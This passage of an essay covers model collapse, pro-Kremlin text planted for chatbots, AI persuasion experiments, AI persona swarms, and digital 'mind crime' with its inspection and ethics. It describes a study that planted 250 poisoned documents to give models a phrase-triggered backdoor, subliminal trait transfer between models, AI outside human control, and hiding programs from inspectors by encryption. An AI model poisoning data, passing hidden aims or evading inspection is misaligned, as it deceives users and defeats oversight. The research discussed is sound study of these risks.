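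Early experiments replaced all earlier data with each new model's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding AI text to the original data. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. When each model learned only from its predecessor's stories, errors grew, and by the eighth generation one model was writing about "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When each model also learned from all the earlier stories, errors stayed level or fell.

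In a simpler model that they could solve exactly, replacing the data multiplies the first model's error by n after n generations. Keeping the data multiplies it by no more than

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds 1.65. After 100 generations the first method has produced 100 times the original error. The sum stays small because the newest batch is only one part in n of the data, which dilutes its mistakes. Having more data is not enough by itself. If developers throw away the originals and train on ever larger sets of purely synthetic data, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which passes 5 after 100 generations and keeps growing.

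*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues. It finds that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "collapse". Dohmatob and colleagues compare a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of real data, and find that the mixed-data model does worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors grow without limit, and find that they don't. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) counts eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers.

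Researchers have still not fully settled when models collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, but it also constructs artificial examples in which they collapse arbitrarily fast. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) still advises developers to keep a high proportion of real data.

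A sudden breakdown looks unlikely, since developers don't delete old web data after training a model, and the leading ones already hold large archives from before 2022. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare material to disappear, which would hurt small languages and minority groups most. The old archives also contain nothing about later events. For recent material, developers have to sort human text from AI text, so anyone who floods the web with AI text makes that sorting more expensive for all of them.

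### Planting text for chatbots to repeat

Some people deliberately pollute the web with material intended for AI systems. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in early 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the sites, and the researchers suspected that the network aimed to get its articles into chatbots' training data and search results.

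In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question and as a request from someone who wanted propaganda. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to a Pravda article.

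Later that year, a team led by Maxim Alyukov published a smaller estimate in a Harvard journal. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Most of the references appeared in answers to narrow questions that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. The team concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in coverage with whatever they found, and doubted that anyone had successfully groomed them.

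The wording of a question matters too. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots. The chatbots cited a source linked to the Russian state in about a tenth of their answers to neutral questions and about a quarter of their answers to hostile ones. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were leading or malicious, so its 33% figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see. But the explanation about gaps is not very reassuring, because anyone who writes first about an obscure subject can supply the answer, and there are many such subjects.

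Planting text also takes few resources. If Pravda articles average 500 words, the network publishes 1.8 billion words a year. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a February 2024 statement by OpenAI's chief executive that its systems produced about 100 billion words a day. At that rate, they could have produced the network's annual output in about 26 minutes.

Other evidence suggests that a small number of planted documents can corrupt a model. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted 250 documents in models' training data, which made the models write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The largest model tested, with 13 billion weights, took about the same number of documents as one a twentieth of its size, although it trained on over 20 times as much text. Making a model write gibberish on cue is much easier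 than changing its answers about a war, and nobody knows whether the number stays so low for the largest models in use.

### How well can AI change people's minds?

The largest experiment on AI persuasion, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models that tried to change their minds, and rated it again. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions across 707 issues, then checked the accuracy of more than 460,000 claims the models made.

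Training a model to persuade and telling it to include many facts increased its persuasiveness the most. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who were initially opposed. About 30% of the claims it produced were wrong, compared with roughly a fifth across all conversations. In general, the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

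In the same month, David Rand and colleagues reported in *Nature* that an AI arguing for Kamala Harris in conversation moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the measured effect of television-style advertisements in earlier American elections. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposition voters was about 10 points. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

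These participants were paid and had agreed to talk to an AI about politics. If only 1% of voters had such a conversation, a 16-point shift among them would move average opinion by 0.16 points. Rival campaigns can also use the same tools, as the strategy-stealing argument implies they should. This may restore the balance of influence between the campaigns, but it doubles the number of persuasive AI systems that get facts wrong.

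An actor could use coordinated AI personas to make a minority view look popular without getting real people to agree to it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) warns of groups of AI agents that imitate human social life. Suppose 100 people post in a forum, 40 for a proposal and 60 against. If an actor adds 50 AI personas who support it, each with its own history and manner, newcomers see 90 for and 60 against.

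A 2025 scandal showed that AI personas can pass as human. University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One account posed as a rape survivor. Users credited the accounts with changing their views more than 100 times, and nobody in the forum knew about the experiment until the researchers told the moderators. After protests over the experiment, the team never published a formal paper, so the result has had little scrutiny.

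*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes this kind of operation, in which people direct the personas, from a true swarm, whose agents share information, adapt to reactions and pursue an aim with some independence. The components of such swarms exist, but nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous ones are in wide use.

### People using AI, and AI acting for itself

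People are behind every documented case so far. Dolezal and colleagues note that website owners publish AI articles mainly to earn money, and bounty hunters sent slop to curl hoping to be paid. Propagandists run the Pravda sites, and researchers instructed the models in the persuasion experiments. Even a swarm would normally serve an aim that somebody had chosen.

AI outside human control could use the same methods without the same limits. Someone who publishes junk for advertising money stops when the money runs out, and a human propagandist has to live in the society that the propaganda confuses. An AI that gets its own information from sensors or private records might be almost unharmed. But an AI that trades with humans would lose something if they stopped believing it.

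AI systems might pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data more readily than people could. Xie and Hu describe experiments on *subliminal learning*, in which a model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, generates data unrelated to that trait. A second model trained on the data acquires the trait, even after researchers filter the data. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same original model. An AI that helped write its successor's training data might therefore pass on aims that no reader could find in the text, though nobody has caught one doing so.

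### What would it cost to keep the pollution out?

A provenance mark is a signed digital record attached to a file that gives its origin and later edits. It can show that a photograph came from a particular camera, but not whether the scene was staged, and editing or copying the file can remove the mark. If 1,000 people each take one photograph of an event and only 50 of their cameras add marks, a viewer who trusts only marked pictures discards 950 genuine ones, including those from witnesses who have old phones or fear being traced. Marks help even less with text, because anyone can retype a chatbot's words.

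Detectors look for signs of AI in a text. Dolezal and colleagues consider them reliable for now, except on very short texts. They consider watermarks, hidden patterns that AI companies put into their models' text, easy to evade. They would prefer to verify that a human was involved.

Curl's experience suggests that this is hard. Stenberg told LWN that when a form asked reporters whether they had used AI, people admitted it three or four times and then stopped admitting it. Banning reporters failed because they could open new accounts the next day.

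Tying accounts to legal identities would close that loophole, but South Korea ran into problems when it tried this. From 2007 the government required users of large websites to verify their identities before posting. The regulator found that the share of malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0%. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of one company's sites, and the Constitutional Court struck the rule down the following year. Identity checks would probably work better against a swarm of 50 fake personas than they did against rude people, because a swarm needs many accounts. But the swarm's operator could rent accounts from real people, and the checks would silence dissidents, whistleblowers and people without papers.

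The surest protection against AI slop is to ignore strangers. Software maintainers could accept code only from people they know, and readers could move to private groups. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) notes that maintainers already weigh a contributor's reputation, but that outside contributions are central to free software. Projects that accepted nothing from newcomers would avoid most slop but would eventually run out of maintainers.

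Retreat also harms the people who stay behind. If half the reliable authors in the earlier example move to a private site, the open site is left with 50 reliable items and 900 worthless ones, and finding an answer there takes over three hours instead of 1 hour 40 minutes. Williams points out that England's common fields disappeared because landowners enclosed them as private property between about 1600 and 1800, not because of overgrazing. Williams fears that AI makes it possible to enclose shared knowledge similarly, turning it into private wealth and burying what remains in spam.

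Humans who held 99% of the world's resources could ignore all information from the other 1%, but they would then have to discover dangerous experiments and escaped organisms there themselves. Even in Australia, where searchers were free to look, the rabbit virus spread well ahead of them.

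## What if an owner fills its own machines with suffering minds?

An owner who created minds on its own computers and made them suffer might leave no trace outside, whereas the people who searched for the rabbit virus at Point Pearce had a dead rabbit to find. Nothing physical would cross the boundary. The victims would all be inside the holding, and everyone else's air, crops and computers would be as safe as before.

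The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this *mind crime* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) describe an AI that creates conscious beings within its own mind and abuses them. Others use the term for any mistreatment of a *digital mind*, a mind that runs on a computer, if such minds are possible. Isolating the owner's machines from the outside world would contain a virus or a propaganda campaign, but mind crime could continue inside them.

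If the minds an owner runs on its own machines can feel, they suffer whether or not outsiders hear of it. Whether hearing of it also harms the outsiders is a separate question.

### Why would anyone make a mind that suffers?

An AI could fill its machines with suffering minds without wanting anyone to suffer. To predict how a person will react to an offer, it can build a model of that person, and better predictions may need more detailed models. If a model reproduces everything in the person's brain that produces fear, running it may produce real fear. An AI preparing for one negotiation might run 10,000 such models of the other side and delete each after getting its response.

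Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that even everyday problems can involve modelling minds. A machine reading toaster oven instructions has to work out what the writer meant. An AI investigating how life might develop on other planets could end up simulating whole civilisations.

Suffering could also arise in a program that isn't simulating anyone. For instance, the most efficient way to manage a computer's memory might be an agent with goals and a model of itself. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger notes that a system that suffers when it fails, and cannot switch the suffering off, has a reason to improve at every kind of task. If such systems learned faster, he suggests, companies would have a commercial motive to build them.

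An owner who cared only about paperclips would have no reason to check whether the minds in its machines were suffering, or to spend extra resources on a painless version. An owner might also torment minds deliberately to threaten outsiders who care about them.

Human owners could do all of this too. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The median estimate was that companies would produce 65% of the digital minds in existence ten years after the first one, and governments 15%. A few participants added misaligned AI systems as possible producers. On the whole, the experts expected these minds' lives to be slightly better than neutral, though a fifth expected more bad than good. One reason for optimism was that happier minds might work better and sell better. That offers little reassurance about an owner who has no customers and does not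 care what its programs feel.

### How many minds fit in one building?

According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about as much computing power as 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple arithmetic operations a second, so the whole site can do about 2.2 × 10²¹ a second.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to do what a human brain can do. Dividing the available computing power by that figure gives 2.2 million minds. But he also finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at less than 10%. The last column of the table is for an owner with 1% of the AI chips sold worldwide up to the end of 2025.

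| Operations per second for one mind | Minds in the largest data centre | Minds for an owner with 1% of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 220 million | 40 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 2.2 million | 400,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 22,000 | 4,000 |
| 10²¹ | 2 | fewer than one |

The table's figures are rougher than they look. Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities, and feeling pain may take more or less. He also assumed enough memory and the right software, and nobody has that software yet. The chip figure is the top speed for low-precision arithmetic.

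Even so, Epoch AI expects the largest AI data center to have more than three times the capacity of Colossus 2 by early 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts, which works out to about 430 watts for each of its 2.2 million possible minds. At that rate, an owner who captured all the light of one star like the Sun could run about 9 × 10²³ minds, roughly 100 trillion times the number of people alive today.

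Running fewer minds at a higher speed would not change the total years of experience, but each mind would live through more of them. In one calendar year, 2.2 million minds at human speed live through 2.2 million years of experience, and so do 2,200 minds at a thousand times human speed. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people, so a single victim might endure a thousand years of misery in one calendar year.

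The misery might also be worse than any human pain. Shulman and Bostrom note that an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no meal or mating adds nearly as much to its reproductive success in the same time. Natural selection would therefore tend to favor making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. An engineer would not be bound by those selection pressures, and could perhaps make either one more intense than anything a human brain can feel.

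The possibility of suffering minds weakens one defence of the strategy-stealing picture, that an owner of 1% of the world can do only 1% of the damage. Suppose the whole world would be worth 100 if used well, and humans use their 99% to produce 99. If the other owner fills its 1% with misery that is k times as bad, per unit of resources, as the human part is good, the total is 99 − k. At k = 99, the misery cancels all the value humans produce. Humans could keep k near 1 by filling their own share with equally intense pleasure, but most people would want to use their share for other things. Anyone who thinks, as Metzinger does, that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness will set k even higher.

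### Can a computation feel anything?

All of this assumes *substrate independence*, the view that the right computation produces experience whatever it runs on. Bostrom and Shulman accept this view and hold that a sufficiently accurate simulation of a human brain would be conscious.

The philosopher David Chalmers uses a thought experiment to argue that chips could support experience. Surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals, so the person goes on talking and acting as before. If chips could not support experience, the person's inner life would have to fade or vanish at some point while they sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds that very hard to believe.

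The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook to write perfect answers to Chinese questions, without understanding either. Searle also remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. If he was right, even a perfect simulation of agony would involve no suffering, and an owner could fill a galaxy with such simulations without hurting anyone.

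Hoel and Aguirre argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that the structure of today's neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious, but they do not rule out artificial consciousness. The DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman writes in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AI systems do not feel or suffer. Bostrom and Shulman think it is not obvious whether they do.

The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed gave a median 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. They put the chance that someone will have created one at 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who take the idea seriously. But in a larger survey they cite, AI researchers and the American public both also put the chance at 50% by 2050.

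The public is divided about whether existing AI systems are sentient. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) cites a survey of 3,500 Americans, conducted between 2021 and 2023, in which 20% thought some AI was already sentient and 69% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), about half of the respondents, who included AI practitioners and members of the public, strongly rejected the idea that AI can be conscious.

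### The case for overriding the owner

Bostrom and Shulman argue that a digital mind with the same experience and abilities as a human has the same moral status, whatever it is made of. On that view, owning a computer doesn't entitle someone to torment the mind inside it, just as owning a house doesn't entitle someone to keep a prisoner in the cellar. The police can free the prisoner without showing that the neighbours suffered any loss.

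Animal law already applies this reasoning to creatures that people own. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which covers England and Wales, makes it a crime to cause an animal unnecessary suffering, even on one's own farm. An inspector who reasonably believes that an animal is suffering may enter a barn without the owner's consent, by force if there is no time to get a warrant, but always needs a warrant to enter a private home.

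Parliament has also acted on evidence short of proof. In 2021 a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch reviewed more than 300 studies and found strong evidence that octopuses and crabs are sentient. Parliament then included them in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) calls the most concrete precedent for laws based on sentience. The Act is mild. It mainly requires ministers to respond to a committee's reports, and it does not ban boiling crabs alive.

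Animal law also shows how a ban on causing suffering can leave a loophole. The 2006 Act forbids only *unnecessary* suffering, and most of the people who decide what is necessary eat meat. An owner could similarly claim that its simulations had to suffer to be accurate.

A farmer and an inspector live under the same government, but the owners of separate star systems might not. For them, the closer precedent is humanitarian intervention, in which one state uses force in another to stop atrocities there. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and within weeks drove out the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed between 1.5 and 2 million people. Vietnam's motives were not mainly humanitarian, and the United Nations kept seating the Khmer Rouge's delegates for years. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop attacks on Albanians in Kosovo, without the Security Council's approval. An independent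 commission later called the campaign illegal but legitimate.

Before those interventions, refugees had crossed the borders and described what was happening. A digital case might lack such evidence because a mind held in a sealed computer cannot flee.

### Reasons to stay out

Rulers have often used other people's suffering as an excuse for conquest. In the 1880s King Leopold II of Belgium presented his rule over the Congo as a campaign against the slave trade, then ran a system of forced labour under which millions died. Russia justified its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 partly by alleging genocide in the east of the country. The International Court of Justice said it had no evidence for the allegation.

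Digital holdings would be even more tempting to conquer. Bostrom and Shulman point out that killing a country's people destroys most of its capacity to produce, whereas an attacker who hacks the computers and replaces the minds on them can keep the whole economy running for its own benefit. A rescuer would also have to capture the machines intact, because bombing them would kill the victims.

A rule that let outsiders enter a holding to stop suffering could also be used against humans. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, many of them after lives in cramped sheds. An AI that wanted human land could cite this, and its case would be stronger than Leopold II's humanitarian case for taking the Congo.

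Uncertainty about sentience makes false accusations likely. If ten of 10,000 data centres tormented minds, a test that detected 90% of those ten but also flagged 5% of the others would flag nine sites correctly and about 500 wrongly. If every flagged site were invaded, more than 98% of the invasions would be unjustified.

An analogy in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, by contrast, supports acting despite uncertainty. Two pest exterminators have sealed a building and are about to release poison gas when one hears what might be knocking. The other says they should go ahead because they can't be sure anyone is inside. That is plainly reckless, and ignoring a data centre might be too. If there were only a 1% chance that 2.2 million suspect programs could suffer, the expected number of victims would be 22,000. But the exterminators can check by opening a door, while outsiders who suspect a data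 centre may have to fight a war. A small chance of sentience is therefore a good reason to take easy precautions but a poor reason to invade.

Suleyman worries that concern for AI welfare will be harmful because an AI trained to think it may have rights would be harder to control. That is a stronger objection to giving AI systems freedom than to banning cruelty toward them. The law protects animals from cruelty without giving them a right to govern themselves. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected the public to distinguish between protection and freedom too. They estimated (median) that ten years after the first digital mind is created, half of citizens would support basic protection from harm and 30% would support civil rights such as self-ownership.

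### What could an inspector see?

An outside observer can't tell whether the minds in a data centre are happy or suffering, because the chips, power use and heat are the same either way. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to put a rough ceiling on the number of minds a site could run. But if the estimate for Colossus 2 were too low by that factor, the uncounted power could run about 880,000 minds.

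Inspectors would therefore have to look inside the computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. Its code could be public, so both sides could check how it worked. It would have full access, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memory of everything else. This would protect the owner's trade secrets and much of its privacy. But if the owner is itself an AI, the inspector would be reading the owner's thoughts.

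Inspecting every program continuously might take as much computing as running them. Spot checks would take much less. An inspector that examined a random 1% of a site's programs each day would have a 95% chance of finding one that ran continuously for 300 days. But it would have only a 1% chance of finding one that ran for a single day, and in that day a mind running a thousand times faster than a human's could experience nearly three years of suffering.

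Owners could also hide programs with *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. An inspector with complete access to the machine would see only data that looks random. Current methods slow programs down by a factor of thousands or more. If the factor were 10,000, Colossus 2 could run about 220 hidden minds, compared with 2.2 million unencrypted ones. Better methods would reduce the slowdown. Outsiders could still treat a refusal to decrypt as suspicious.

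Distance would add long delays. If a witness sent a warning from a site ten light years away and rescuers set out as soon as it arrived, traveling at half the speed of light, they would reach the site 30 years after the warning was sent. By then a site the size of Colossus 2 could have produced 66 million years of suffering.

Even an inspector who could read every line of code might not know what to look for. Some AI systems are trained with numerical rewards, and in a task of fixed length, a system that receives between −10 and 0 at each step can learn the same behaviour as one that receives between 0 and 10. Nobody knows whether the first system would feel punished and the second rewarded, or whether either would feel anything. Asking them might not settle it, because a developer can train a system to say that it is happy.

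The law would also need definitions that do not exist yet. The United Nations Convention against Torture covers severe pain that someone inflicts intentionally, for a purpose such as punishment or extracting information, with an official's involvement. A memory manager that happened to suffer would fall outside that definition. Metzinger defines negative experience much more broadly, as any conscious state that a system would avoid if it had the choice. That might include boredom, or grief that someone would rather not feel but would not want to lose the ability to feel.

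Bostrom and Shulman would let a contented digital actor play a character in pain, but not if the actor's method created an inner character who really suffered. They also think people should avoid creating a miserable mind even if it approves of its own existence, because an engineer could build in the approval. These distinctions are sensible, but an inspector would need a reliable test for them in a running program, and that test does not yet exist. Rules for a settled galaxy that forbid astronomical suffering, such as Forethought's code, would need the same test.

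*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) proposes setting aside whether an AI is conscious and asking whether its states are good or bad for it, arguing that researchers can make more progress on the second question. This might help a careful developer, who could avoid building systems with bad states even without knowing whether anyone would feel them. It would help less in judging an accusation that an owner is making minds suffer, because a program's bad states harm no one if nobody feels them.

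### Banning conscious machines altogether

Metzinger proposes a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. The ban would apply whether the resulting minds were blissful or tormented, so nobody would need to tell the two apart. He argues that nobody should risk a huge and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons, and that the size of this risk is impossible to calculate without a theory of consciousness or of suffering. He would revise the ban as knowledge improved, ending it early or extending it.

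He also offers a start on the missing theory by proposing four conditions that he thinks any suffering system must meet. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have states that it experiences as bad, and be unable to recognise those states as mere representations in its own mind. If he is right, a developer could prevent suffering by blocking any one of the four, for example by building machines that lack a self-model, without first solving the whole problem of consciousness. An inspector could also rule out suffering in many programs by showing that one of the conditions was absent. But Metzinger does not claim that the four together are sufficient, so finding all of them would not prove that a system was suffering.

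Metzinger acknowledges that the ban has a drawback. The research needed to recognise artificial suffering might be what first creates it, and malicious people could use the results to cause suffering more efficiently. But stopping the research would leave inspectors without a test for artificial suffering. Caviola and Saad's respondents worried that a pause would push work underground or let countries that ignored it move ahead, and that digital minds would then arrive suddenly, in a world with far more computers to run them on.

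Even so, when asked to set aside whether anyone could enforce a moratorium on digital minds until 2040, only eight of 65 respondents thought it would be bad.

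## Are people harmed by distant events they merely know about?

People who hear that an owner is tormenting digital minds may lose sleep over it. The owner caused their sleeplessness and does not compensate them, so it is a spillover by the usual definition. But the same reasoning covers owners who hurt nobody. Suppose an owner grinds up the rings of an uninhabited planet to make paperclips, and ten billion people in other star systems hate the idea. None of them would ever have visited the rings, and they are affected only by the news.

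If people's distress at distant events counts as a spillover, almost anything an owner does could give others grounds to object. Yet after one oil spill, economists estimated a loss of this kind at billions of dollars, although most of the people included in the estimate would never visit the affected coast.

### Mill and the thief

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered people who regard any conduct they dislike as an injury to themselves. For example, a religious bigot accused of ignoring other people's feelings may reply that they ignore his by persisting in worship he finds abominable. Mill answered that a believer's feeling for his own creed and the bigot's offense at it are no more comparable than an owner's wish to keep his purse and a thief's wish to take it.

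The comparison assumes that a creed belongs to its believer, which the bigot denies. Mill's argument is stronger when he reverses the roles. Suppose a country with a Muslim majority banned pork because the sight of people eating it sincerely revolted most citizens. English Protestants would object, but many of them wanted to ban things that revolted them. To defend those bans and condemn this one, they would have to claim that only people who are right may persecute others, and that they are the ones who are right, which nobody would accept from an opponent.

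Mill even defended the Mormons of Utah, whose polygamy he detested, against a writer who wanted to civilise them by force. He saw no reason for people thousands of miles away to end a practice merely because it scandalised them. But his defence applied only if the community left other nations alone and let dissatisfied members leave, and if the people who suffered under its laws had not asked outsiders for help. A mind locked inside its owner's computer cannot leave or ask for help, so Mill's argument does not protect an owner who torments it.

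### Distress at bare knowledge

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart returned to the problem in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). Cuypers (2024) explains in *H. L. A. Hart on Legal Moralism and Social Morality* that Hart revised Mill's principle to deal with cases, such as bigamy, in which everyone consents or nobody suffers physical harm. Hart thought the law could punish a bigamist for a public wedding that offends believers, much as it punishes a nuisance, and still leave alone an unmarried couple who live together quietly.

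He opposed punishing people for causing distress that comes merely from others' knowledge that they are doing something wrong. That would amount to punishing them because others object to what they do, and it would leave people free to do only what nobody seriously minds.

Hart's argument is a good reason not to give people a legal right to be protected from such distress, but it does not show that the distress is unreal or trivial. Anyone adding up all the gains and losses would still have to decide whether and how to count it.

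### Which preferences should count?

Suppose 1,000 people follow a way of life that is worth 100 units to each of them, or 100,000 in total. If ten billion outsiders each dislike it by 0.00001 units, the dislike cancels the benefit. Each outsider's dislike is only a ten-millionth the size of each follower's benefit, and a settled galaxy could hold far more than ten billion outsiders.

The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare, against examples like this by arguing that real bigots never have desires strong enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, points out that even weak desires can outweigh that suffering if there are enough bigots. Giving their preferences less weight would not solve the problem, since adding more bigots could make up for it.

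The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude such preferences altogether. He distinguished a *personal preference*, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from an *external preference*, about what other people should get. A white applicant might favour a law school that excludes black students because this improves the applicant's own chances, or because the applicant despises black people. Dworkin would count only the first reason. He argued that counting external preferences would make people's chances depend on how much others respect them or their way of life, and would amount to counting some people twice.

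Hart objected that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who hold them, because not all their wishes are weighed equally. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting does not settle the question, since it persuades only people who already think external preferences should not count. But he thinks Dworkin was right to exclude them, because a calculation meant to give everyone equal concern would defeat its own purpose if it gave weight to the wish that some people matter less.

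The economist John Harsanyi at first used a narrower filter, which removed only wishes that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help that person hurt another. He later accepted Dworkin's wider exclusion. The people who mourn the planetary rings bear no malice, so Harsanyi's original filter would keep their wishes, while Dworkin's would probably remove them.

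A wide filter can also remove too much. In Chang's example, environmentalists enjoy recycling because they believe in it. A planner who ignored that satisfaction because it stems from a moral conviction would have a reason to stop them. Chang therefore counts moral views when they shape what people want for their own lives. Someone who objects morally to seeing pornography has a claim about what appears on public billboards, but not about what the neighbours read at home. This is close to Hart's distinction between a public wedding and a private household.

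### The stranger who recovered

According to desire theories of welfare, a person's life goes well when they get what they want. Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, calls the simplest version the Unrestricted Theory because it counts every desire, whatever its object. On this theory, distant events can affect the welfare of people who never hear of them. The ten billion are worse off as soon as the owner destroys the rings, even if the news won't reach them for centuries.

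Parfit rejected the Unrestricted Theory with an example. He meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and he strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit ever learning of it. The theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he found implausible.

Parfit preferred to count only desires about one's own life. Suppose he is an exile who can get no news of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, that is terrible for the child, but on this view it does not make Parfit's life go worse. If the children's lives go badly because he raised them badly, his own life does go worse, because he wanted to be a good parent and failed. By the same reasoning, losing the rings would not harm people who merely liked the idea of them, but it might harm someone who had spent a career trying to save them.

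Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that this restriction works. Many sports fans want their team to win as strongly as they want many things in their own lives, and a win seems to be a good thing in the fan's life even though the desire is about the team. If so, it is hard to see why the end of the rings could not be a bad thing in an admirer's life. Heathwood says philosophers still have not agreed on a solution to what he calls the problem of remote desires.

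The distress itself is easier to classify, because almost any theory of welfare counts misery as bad for the person who feels it, whatever caused it. People made miserable by the news are to that extent worse off, and Mill and Hart could both have accepted this without giving them any power over the owner.

### Offence at things unseen

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg asked whether some kinds of bare knowledge deserve more weight. He held that preventing harm to others is always a good reason for a criminal law (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Limits of Law*), and he treated offence as a separate, weaker reason. In *Offense to Others* (1985) he distinguished nuisances, such as a foul smell on a bus, from *profound offence*, such as the outrage people feel when someone mutilates a corpse or desecrates a sacred object. A passenger can escape the smell by leaving the bus, but people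 can feel profound offence anywhere, because the thought of the act is enough to cause it.

Feinberg nevertheless concluded that profound offence rarely justifies banning what people do in private. A stranger who hears about the corpse is upset because the act seems wrong, and would think it just as wrong if it had stayed secret. The stranger is therefore not complaining of a personal injury, though the dead man's widow might be, since it was her husband's body.

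The same is true of most people who would hate what the paperclip maker does to the rings. They would be distressed because they think the loss is bad, so either it was bad before they heard of it or their distress is based on a mistake.

### What was Alaska's coast worth to people who never went there?

*Existence value* is economists' term for the value people place on something they will never use. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The state government hired economists led by Richard Carson to estimate what the spill had cost Americans who had no plans to visit the coast.

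In 1991 interviewers described the damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill to 1,043 people around the United States, using maps and photographs. The interviewers then described a plan to prevent a second such spill over the next ten years by having two ships escort every tanker through the area. Each person said how they would vote if the plan cost their household a single extra tax payment of $10, $30, $60 or $120, which the researchers assigned at random. About two thirds said they would vote for it at $10 and about a third at $120. From these answers and a follow-up question, the researchers estimated that the median household would pay about $31. Multiplied by some 90 million households, that comes to $2.8 billion. Exxon settled the state and federal governments' cases in 1991 for a little over $1 billion.

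In "Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?" (1994), the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argued that the answers to such surveys do not measure preferences, since the amounts people offer hardly change with the size of the benefit. In a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, people offered about $80 on average to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Diamond and Hausman suspected that respondents were expressing support for a good cause, or judging what would be best for the country.

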